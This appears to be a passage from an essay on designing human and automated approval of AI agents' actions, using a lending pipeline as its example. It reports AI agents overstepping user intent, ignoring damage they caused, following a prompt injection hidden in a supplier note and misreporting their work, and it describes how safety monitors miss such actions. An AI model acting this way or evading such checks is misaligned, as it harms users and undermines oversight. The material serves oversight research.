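Both methods fail if the model's confidence is wrong. A model is well calibrated if, among the loans it gives a 2% chance of being bad, about 2% turn out bad. Suppose the agent estimates that loans to a group of newly opened restaurants each have a 0.2% chance of being bad, but the true figure is 5%. Because 0.2% is below the 0.37% threshold, the pipeline pays them all out without review. Of 1,000 such loans, 50 are bad, and each skipped review would have been worth about $556.

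An overconfident model therefore keeps the cases that most need review from reaching an officer. An underconfident model only wastes officers' time, and they soon tell the lender. Nobody complains about overconfidence, so the lender learns of it only when loans go unpaid. Some errors never lead to a visible loss, and an agent that sends customer records to the wrong supplier may cause none for years.

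The remedy is to review a random sample of the cases the model was sure about. Sixty loans from the badly judged group would contain about three bad ones, but would most likely contain none if the stated rate were correct. The sample costs $1,500 in officers' time, and the lender can use the results later to argue for relaxing a gate.

The right *p* can also change from hour to hour. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent's earlier errors help predict later ones. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, although its search had already found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing from a file that contained it.

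Yan and colleagues fitted a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. It predicted errors in unseen sessions better than a model without memory, in coding logs and in 950 benchmark runs. The coding result rests on only 52 errors with provisional labels, and the team calls the analysis exploratory. An early error may also be a sign of a hard task rather than a cause of later ones, but that hardly matters for choosing what to review. If an agent normally errs on 0.3% of loans and that rate triples after a mistake, its next few proposals move from below the threshold to well above it.

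### When more requests make a pipeline less safe

The formula values each review separately, as though the officer's fortieth review of the day were as good as the first. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* drops that assumption. In the simulation, a language model gives each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. The pipeline sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after *ℓ* requests is:

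*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

When *C*, the reviewer's capacity, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

A dangerous action can now get through in two ways. The model may score it below the threshold, or a tired reviewer may approve it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first problem and worsens the second. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions for review, and 42% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. When Turan doubled the capacity to 50, the best share to send rose to 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% under full review.

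Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the main result follows almost directly from that assumption. If reviewers lose attention quickly enough, asking them about everything must eventually backfire. The high failure rates reflect a weak risk score and a deliberately difficult set of actions.

The simulation is still useful because it shows a cost that the formula leaves out. Suppose an officer is past capacity and has 20 more loans to review, each with a 2% chance of losing $20,000. Under Turan's curve, one extra request lowers the catch rate on each of those loans by two percentage points, which costs the lender 20 × 0.02 × 0.02 × $20,000, or $160. An extra review is therefore worth adding if its own value is $195, but not if it is $100. A lender with tired officers should rank loans by *V* and stop well before *V* reaches zero.

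Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky. Each of the three "reviewers" was a language model told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. We can't infer from this how much real reviewers would disagree, but it illustrates a problem with estimating *p*: officers with different standards can disagree about whether a proposal is wrong.

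### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which fixed rules allow some actions and a model judges the rest. The rules allow actions that only read or search files, as well as edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode also suspends the broadest of the users' own allow rules, because those would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

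The check works in two steps. A fast filter allows or blocks each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a slower step reasons through the same material to decide whether the block was right. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two steps together blocked 0.4%.

The second step also released some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The filter missed 6.6% of them and the full check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full check could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the check. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean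 up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the check to allow an action. This could also help a lender, where an officer might judge a loan better from the figures than from the agent's argument for it. But without the explanations, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

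Auto mode never approves some actions. Anthropic gives the example of sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company can also prohibit other actions.

When the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 checked actions to accumulate 20 false blocks, so reaching the limit usually means that something is wrong. This fits the finding by Yan and colleagues that errors cluster. But as with Bainbridge's operators, the person who takes over may not know what the agent was doing.

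### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex starts from a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can use only certain files and network connections. Codex works freely inside it and needs approval to go outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI wanted an alternative to asking the user. Some users were so tired of the requests that they removed the sandbox, and others wrote rules allowing any command that began with "python".

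With Auto-review, a separate agent decides on these requests. In Trębacz and colleagues' example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so the user had to answer three requests instead of 720.

The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. This figure can't be compared with the results for Anthropic's check, which come from real cases. Both companies warn that their systems make mistakes, and Auto-review also never examines what happens inside the sandbox. The limits that users set on files and network access therefore matter a great deal. They were still the basis of Codex's design in November 2026, when *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described how Codex enforces them.

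The two systems also differ in what they give the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent receives the messages Codex shows to the user and the results of earlier commands, and it can look up missing facts. This helps the reviewer judge unusual requests, but also exposes it to Codex's own account of events. Anthropic tried giving its reviewer such material and found that the reviewer caught fewer overreaching actions.

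OpenAI stops the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Because the second limit counts only recent reviews, occasional refusals over a long session don't add up to a stop, as they could under Anthropic's limit of 20. A user can overrule a refusal only for one attempt at that exact action, and the reviewing agent can refuse again if the policy forbids the action outright. A lender could limit overrides in the same way, so that an officer who overrides a block on one restaurant's loan doesn't also approve later ones.

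### Whether agents know when to ask

Rules and checks outside the agent would matter less if the agent reliably asked for approval when it should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this in ten language models with 156 short scenarios. Each scenario contains an instruction, some background and a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse.

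The core of the test is 48 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes moving an image to the trash in one version and deleting it permanently in the other.

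Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and the models agreed with their majority answer between 51% and 73% of the time. That score means little, because Pochampally's simple rule, which looked for risky words and for phrases suggesting missing information, scored 69%, higher than eight of the ten models. The rule's answer changed in only nine of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' behaviour shifted in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them.

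Whether the user had requested the action had the largest effect: the models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they acted by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs used to measure them also differed in some other way by accident.

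The most worrying result for approval gates is that every model asked the user less often when doing tasks with simulated tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments on these scenarios but in 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, and the tasks never mentioned permission, so the cause is unclear. But real work resembles the tasks more than the judgments. If a lender tests its agent by asking "Should you check with an officer before making this loan?", the agent could say yes but rarely check when it makes loans.

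A plain "yes" to a model's question led to action 97.5% of the time when the question was a simple request for permission, but only a third of the time when it was about timing. An approver who can only click "approve" may therefore leave the agent stuck if the question is whether to pay the restaurant today or on Friday.

The scenarios were short and invented, the reference group was only three students, and newer models may do better. Pochampally's most practical finding probably doesn't depend on these limits. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models tested got 97% to 100% of the decisions right. So a lender should write down that loans above $10,000 need an officer, and have the pipeline hold those loans whether or not the agent requests review, rather than tell the agent to use good judgment about when to involve one.

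## How the shared model assembles what the approver sees

Once the pipeline has held the restaurant's loan, the credit officer judges it using an approval request that software assembled from the shared model. Suppose the restaurant owes a final $5,400 on a new oven, due in January. The agent forecasts an $18,000 shortfall between January and March, so a $20,000 loan looks sufficient. But if that forecast leaves out the oven payment, the restaurant will end March $3,400 short even with the loan. The payment must pass through several steps to reach the officer's screen, and any of them can omit it.

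### Collecting and matching records

In August, the owner mentioned the payment in an email to the lender's support team about something else. Software reads the email and saves what seems worth keeping. Later searches can recover the sum and the date if it saves "$5,400 due in January for oven", but not if it saves "customer mentioned equipment costs".

*Agentic Context Management* (Dadhich, 2026) calls this failure lost detail. It also describes an audit of one popular memory library for AI agents, in which only 38 of 10,134 stored entries were usable. These are a vendor's claims, since Dadhich's company, Maximem, sells a competing product.

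Conversations that nobody writes down don't enter the model. In October the owner told one of the lender's salespeople by phone that the oven's supplier would wait until April for payment. The salesperson made no note, so the model still has only the January date.

The software must also attach the email to the right business. To do this, it has to combine records under various names into one entry per restaurant. Walmart engineers Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) show in *Entity Resolution in Practice* how this goes wrong with two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. Another record contains only the name. Nothing in it conflicts with either restaurant, so the software matches it to both, concludes that all the records belong together, and merges the two restaurants without comparing them directly.

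On a benchmark of five million records, this kind of chaining cut the software's F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the software's matches that are right with the share of true matches it finds. A merge like this could put another restaurant's sales in the approval request, where they would look ordinary.

Pavani and colleagues recommend comparing a few records from each group directly before merging the groups, which kept the score at 0.667. They also use hard rules, such as "different phone number means different restaurant". A rule that strict can split one restaurant into two when its number changes, and the oven debt may then be attached to the wrong one.

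### Conflicting and outdated records

Later in October the lender imports the restaurant's bookkeeping file, which lists the $5,400 as due in April. The supplier may have agreed to wait, or the bookkeeper may have typed the wrong month. The software now has two dates for one payment, and it should pass both along with a note that they conflict.

Agents often drop one side of a disagreement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicting figures in the documents for 11 company-review tasks and had three language models write reports on the risks. A single agent flagged 16.2% of the conflicts. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading to other agents, the team found both figures more often than the single agent did (68.7% of cases, against 50.2%) but flagged only 13.2% of the conflicts. The readers had left figures out of their summaries,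 so the lead received both in only 24.4% of cases. The best result, 24.2% flagged, came when the lead could choose whether to delegate.

The instructions didn't mention the planted conflicts, and agents told to look for contradictions might find more. Having one agent read both figures also helped. In those cases, the delegating team flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, while a single agent working alone flagged 22.5% of the same ones. A lender could therefore give everything about one debt to the same agent.

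Updating the record next can remove the disagreement permanently. According to *MoM* (2026), some memory systems overwrite the old entry, so a wrong update can't be reversed. Others keep old entries but use the one with the latest timestamp, without marking the conflict as unresolved. Either kind of system uses the April entry instead of the January one. That is correct here, but the officer never learns that there was any doubt.

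Keeping both the old and current values helps only if the agent can tell which is current. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered 100 questions from a store of facts, which held both an outdated and a current value for 74 of them. The model got 12% to 26% of those 74 right, depending on how much of the store it received, and 88% to 100% of the other 26. The updates were artificial and the model may have fallen back on what it learned in training, so it might do better with facts it never saw there, such as a restaurant's debts.

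*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes an update method that merges old and new entries but keeps links to every original source. With those links, the officer could open both the email and the bookkeeping file.

Dates need similar care. *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (2026) describes a design in which every item shows when it was created and last updated, its current state, and the person or team responsible for it. But an entry created in October can describe the restaurant as it was in June, if the bookkeeper last worked on the file then.

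### Retrieving and summarising

The shared model holds far more about the restaurant than an agent can usefully read, so the agent searches it for whatever seems relevant to the loan. A search by meaning can find the oven email under "debts" even if the owner never used that word, while a keyword search is better for exact names and contract numbers. Dadhich recommends combining them, but points out that either can still find one relevant document and miss a second that changes what the first one means. The lender's agent, for example, might find the bookkeeping entry and miss the email that contradicts it. Most tests of search software don't detect this problem, because they count a search as successful when it finds one correct document.

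The agent then reduces its findings to a few lines, where an estimate can easily look like a fact. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

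"Slow-season shortfall: $18,000" has the same defect. It is a forecast that doesn't include the oven, but it looks like a line from the restaurant's accounts.

### Stores of past decisions

Companies are already building systems of this kind for their own staff. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe a tool that answers employees' questions from OpenAI's internal data. It draws on six kinds of context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six layer context system*:

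- descriptions of the data tables and past queries on them
- experts' notes on what the data mean and where they fall short
- the code that produces each table
- Slack messages and company documents
- corrections from earlier conversations
- live queries, for when the stored information is missing or outdated

The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's own test, the agent took over 22 minutes to answer one question without its memory and 1 minute 22 seconds with it. The faster time doesn't show that the answer was more accurate.

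Some systems also store past decisions and the reasons for them. The credit officer might learn that a colleague lent to this restaurant last winter despite its weak score, because the owner showed signed catering contracts, and that the restaurant repaid the loan.

Such stores are often sold as "context graphs", a term the venture capital firm Foundation Capital promoted in December 2025. The firm's *Context graphs, one month in* argues that a company must record its reasoning as decisions happen because nobody can reconstruct it later. Foundation Capital, which invests in startups, also says that startups building these stores have an opportunity that established software companies can't easily take away.

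In Forrester's *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, an analyst replied that many disciplines had long been building parts of the same thing. The software vendor ServiceNow has nonetheless announced a product called Context Engine, and the database company Neo4j uses *What are decision traces in a context graph?* to promote its own memory software for recording how agents reached their decisions.

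The technical papers are clearer about what such a store should contain. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) links each decision in a factory to its evidence, the records it affected, the action that followed and the outcome, so a manager can list every decision about one work order. *DNative-Twin* (2026) adds the version of the information used, the policies in force and who had authority to decide. Without the version, an auditor could unfairly blame the officer for ignoring a fact that arrived a week after the decision.

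How software organises these records affects their usefulness. In *Decision Context* (2026), a plain search through an agent's past sessions scored 55%, while versions that linked or annotated the records scored 70% to 95%.

The recorded reasons may still be false. The Multiplex's *Context graphs*, a critical blog post, asks whether these stores capture every essential decision, whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and whether a company should keep such material at all. An officer who approved a loan to meet a quarterly target will probably write "strong seasonal recovery", and the next officer may treat that as evidence about the restaurant.

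### Evidence that better context helps

More context about an action can make a reviewer noticeably more accurate, at least when the reviewer is software. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions to test the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context. It added information about whether a code repository was public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work, as well as rules for handling sensitive data. The check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

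The improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where the check caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were artificial, and Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected safe actions. Still, the result makes sense, because sending code to a repository can be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. But more text doesn't always help, since the check had done worse when it also received the agent's own account.

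The evidence for human reviewers is harder to interpret. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial in which 167 professional security analysts each judged whether 25 emails were phishing, meaning attempts to trick the recipient into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. One group saw the emails in random order, with no help. A second group saw the emails that Microsoft's agent had classified as malicious before the rest, but didn't know an agent was involved. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the second, along with the agent's verdicts and short explanations.

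Bono calculated that analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent flagged would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as they did without the agent, and that their F1 would rise by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. In the trial, the analysts reviewed all 25 emails. Both figures also assume that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the study's 93 real emails. If the agent raises no false alarms, analysts who see only its alarms can't raise any either, which explains much of the gain in F1. When the agent made more mistakes and a higher share of the emails were malicious, the gain in speed fell to 3.1 times.

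About 83% of the gain in speed came from leaving out emails the agent judged harmless, and only 17% from its verdicts and explanations. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for choosing cases well than for giving the approver better information.

Bono also planted false verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who could see the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while the unaided group missed 17%. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, the two groups did about equally badly. Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing what the agent has cleared. But the unaided analysts caught 83% of those planted errors, so another option is to have people check a sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdict. (The next section looks at why explanations can mislead.)

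### Requests that don't inform

Many approval requests describe an action without showing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found this problem in 31 of its 290 reports of file damage. The reports are public complaints, so they don't show how common such requests are. In one example, a user wanted to replace a single word in a file, and the coding agent Codex asked them to approve a long line of shell code. Codex also offered to stop asking about that type of editing command.

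The agent's own account doesn't reliably supply the missing information. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The researchers built a file system that records which files a command actually changes and holds the changes until the user has reviewed them. A loan request could likewise state that the restaurant will owe $22,000, rather than show the command that creates the loan.

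An action can also look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

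Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers answer 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
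| The same information, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

d′, the measure of how well people tell bad proposals from good ones, rose from about 1.3 with the first design to 1.8 with the last, so people judged better rather than just refusing more. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the data fit anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Rearranging made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work than in the study, and people may not spend half a minute reading each one.

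Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a design that listed what a task required and what the agent had assumed, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Among 12 people who used both this design and an ordinary log, accuracy was 77% with the list and 73% with the log, a difference too small to mean much. They found errors faster with the list. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 with the log. The green ticks beside met requirements may have reassured them, even though a tick meant only that the agent believed it had met the requirement.

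A log may not show everything an approver wants to know. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

### Information and judgment

Even a complete, well-designed request may lack what an experienced colleague would have added. Torniai, in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, doubts that Block's model can coordinate a large company without the judgment that managers build up over years. Torniai gives the example of a technician who hears a bearing failing before any sensor detects it, which is knowledge that no system records. Similarly, a lending manager might know that a particular borrower pays suppliers late every winter but has never missed a payroll. The model can store every payment date and still not indicate which ones should worry the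 officer. Torniai also asks who checks the model's priorities when they drift, and how an employee could challenge its recommendation without a formal way to do so.

In reply, one could argue from Dorsey and Botha's plan to leave the hardest decisions to people that the model frees approvers to use their judgment. An officer who no longer spends an hour collecting sales figures can spend it deciding whether the owner's plan is realistic. Bono's trial offers some support, since analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the unaided group, though both groups spent about the same time overall.

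That reply is convincing only if the lender lets officers keep the hour they save. A lender that doubles their caseload instead will get faster approvals but no additional judgment. Collecting the figures also kept officers in touch with customers, so a lender that automates that work should give them another way to stay in touch.

### A worked approval request

On 1 December the officer receives a request to lend the restaurant $20,000 and collect $22,000 from its card sales over six months. The officer reads that nobody can recall the money once it is sent, and that the options are to approve, change or refuse the loan, or to question the owner first. The expected result is $2,000 to spare at the end of March, or a $3,400 shortage if the oven payment falls in January. The evidence follows, with each item's age counted from the date it describes, not the date it entered the database.

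| Type | Item | Source | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | Card sales of $41,000 in November | Lender's payment records | 1 day |
| Recorded fact | Earlier loan of $8,000, repaid on time | Lender's loan records | 14 months |
| Estimate | Shortfall of $18,000 from January to March, not counting the oven | Agent's forecast from card sales and the owner's list of costs | Sales: 1 day; costs: 5 months |
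| Estimate | 5% chance of default | Agent's calculation from sales records | 1 day |
| Gap: sources disagree | $5,400 for the oven, due in January or April | Owner's email (January); bookkeeping file (April) | Email: 4 months; file: 6 weeks |
| Gap: out of date | Debts to other lenders | Credit report | 11 months |
| Gap: no record | Cash sales | None | Unknown |

The date of the oven payment determines whether $20,000 is enough, so the officer phones the owner, who says the supplier agreed to wait until April. The officer adds this to the record, with the date of the call and the owner as the source, then asks about cash sales and other debts before deciding.

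## What happens when proposer and approver rely on the same information

The officer's phone call settled the date of the oven payment because the owner had information that the shared model lacked. An officer who only reread the record would have checked the agent's work against the same data the agent had used. A second check protects most when it fails on different cases from the first, and a shared model can make both fail on the same cases.

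### How errors overlap

Consider only the loan applications that the lender ought to refuse. The agent errs if it proposes such a loan, and the officer errs if they would approve it. The lender pays out a bad loan only when both err on the same application. If the agent errs with probability *a* and the officer with probability *b*, the chance that both err is:

*P(both err) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))*

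Here *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two always err together. If an error counts as 1 and a correct judgment as 0, the covariance of the two scores is *P(both err) − ab*, the amount by which joint errors exceed what chance would produce. By definition, *r* is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)), and rearranging gives the formula.

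If the agent and the officer each err on 10% of bad applications, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Both err | Agent's bad proposals that the officer stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

In every row, the officer would wrongly approve 10% of all bad applications if they reviewed them all. But at the gate, the only bad applications the officer sees are those the agent has already misjudged.

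A small correlation between two checkers' errors can still matter when one errs much more often than the other. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86%. With error rates that far apart, the correlation between their errors couldn't have been higher than 0.14, and it was about 0.09. The catch rates are easier to interpret, because they show that the testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those that it missed.

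Both checkers will inevitably miss some of the same problems, because a clever fraud is hard for anyone to spot. The shared model adds to these shared misses when it gives them both the same wrong fact.

### A wrong revenue figure

Suppose the shared model has merged another restaurant's card sales into this one's record, so the record shows $41,000 for November instead of the true $26,000. The agent calculates that sales will cover the repayments and proposes the loan. The officer opens the sales chart, finds $41,000 and agrees. The log now contains two judgments in favour of the loan, but both depend on the same wrong number.

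Now suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications that it should refuse. In 50 of them, the shared model overstates revenue, and both the agent and the officer accept all 50. In the other 950, the revenue figure is right, and the agent and the officer each wrongly accept 5%, independently of each other. The agent then proposes about 98 bad loans, and the officer approves 52 of them. The correlation between their errors is 0.49. If each made errors at the same overall rate but independently, the officer would approve only about ten bad loans.

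Training the officer wouldn't help much. An officer who never misjudged a loan with correct figures would still approve the 50 with wrong figures, so training would prevent only two bad loans. Correcting half of the wrong figures would prevent 25.

### An agent's preference set by coin flip

Errors can also overlap when the data are correct, because an approver may adopt the proposer's view. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

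Fifty professional analysts evaluated an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst worked with Claude Code and had to make four choices with no single right answer. Each choice could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold.

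For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which of two options the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. The agent could not falsify data, and it could change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

They went with the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would be expected by chance. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the rate for each choice:

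| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the whole membership | 81% |

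An option's share of the choices was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The 95% confidence interval is 60 to 83 points, and even the low end is a large effect.

The agent was also randomly assigned a preference about the final recommendation, which had a weaker effect. Analysts recommended extending the service 54% of the time when the agent favoured extending it and 36% when the agent opposed it. In the planned analysis, the difference was 17 points with a *p*-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. By then the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for judgment.

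But the agent had already influenced that estimate. The four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or drop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. Still, it suggests that a gate at the end of a pipeline may come too late. By the time a credit officer sees "5% chance of default", the agent has already chosen which months count as the slow season and which restaurants to use for comparison.

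After the task, the analysts explained their choices without access to the conversation. In these explanations, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Average confidence was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once. A lender therefore can't tell how much its officers depend on the agent by reading their reasons or asking how confident they are.

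People are influenced in this way without AI too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as they swayed students' valuations, but the students admitted being influenced and the agents largely denied it.

### How far the trial can be trusted

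Both options were defensible each time, so the 86% isn't an error rate. An analyst with no strong preference between two good methods loses little by taking the one the agent suggests. The participants also recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. The trial is good evidence that an agent can decide open questions for an expert, but it doesn't measure how often experts accept an agent's mistakes.

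The sample was small, and the study used only one task and synthetic data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, notes that nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience of data analysis, and that they knew the methods but were new to farming. A credit officer who has assessed restaurants for ten years might have firmer opinions. However, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

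Registering a plan before a study starts stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering late would weaken a borderline result, but it matters less for an effect of 72 points.

The agent was told to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent might push less. But according to Cornelißen, an agent with no assigned side still chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Without the coin flips, nearly all the analysts would have had an agent that favored those options, and nobody could have separated its influence from the analysts' own views.

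Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent. Six of them made serious mistakes in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it, and the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The groups weren't randomized, so they may have differed in other ways, and 11 people is a small sample. The gap is still large enough to take seriously. The agent seems to have prevented some plain mistakes while taking over choices that the analysts were supposed to make.

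### Written reasons from the proposer

Approval requests usually include the agent's reasons, on the theory that an approver who can follow the argument will notice when it is bad. But a written reason may make the approver more likely to agree without adding any new evidence.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Evaluators who saw the recommendation were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended than those who worked alone, especially when it recommended rejection.

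Both groups with AI made better decisions than the people working alone. The written reasons made people comply more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. People agreed with the AI more when its reasons were persuasively written and consistent across the judging criteria. Consistency is weak evidence that the model is right, since a model that misunderstands an idea may misjudge it in the same direction on every criterion. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the reasons led people to reject more unusual ideas with high potential. The same tendency could hurt the restaurant that has become a supper club.

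In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 online participants predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set income. Some participants saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the four groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive version had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

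In a follow-up analysis, explanations increased reliance on the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as on its correct ones. In signal detection terms, they made people more willing to accept predictions but no better at telling good ones from bad. The participants weren't experts, and the model, GPT-4o, was old by 2026. Participants learned the right answer after each decision, as credit officers rarely do, and this feedback should have taught them when to distrust the AI.

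Experts may handle AI explanations better than laypeople. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged images of skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a written explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did.

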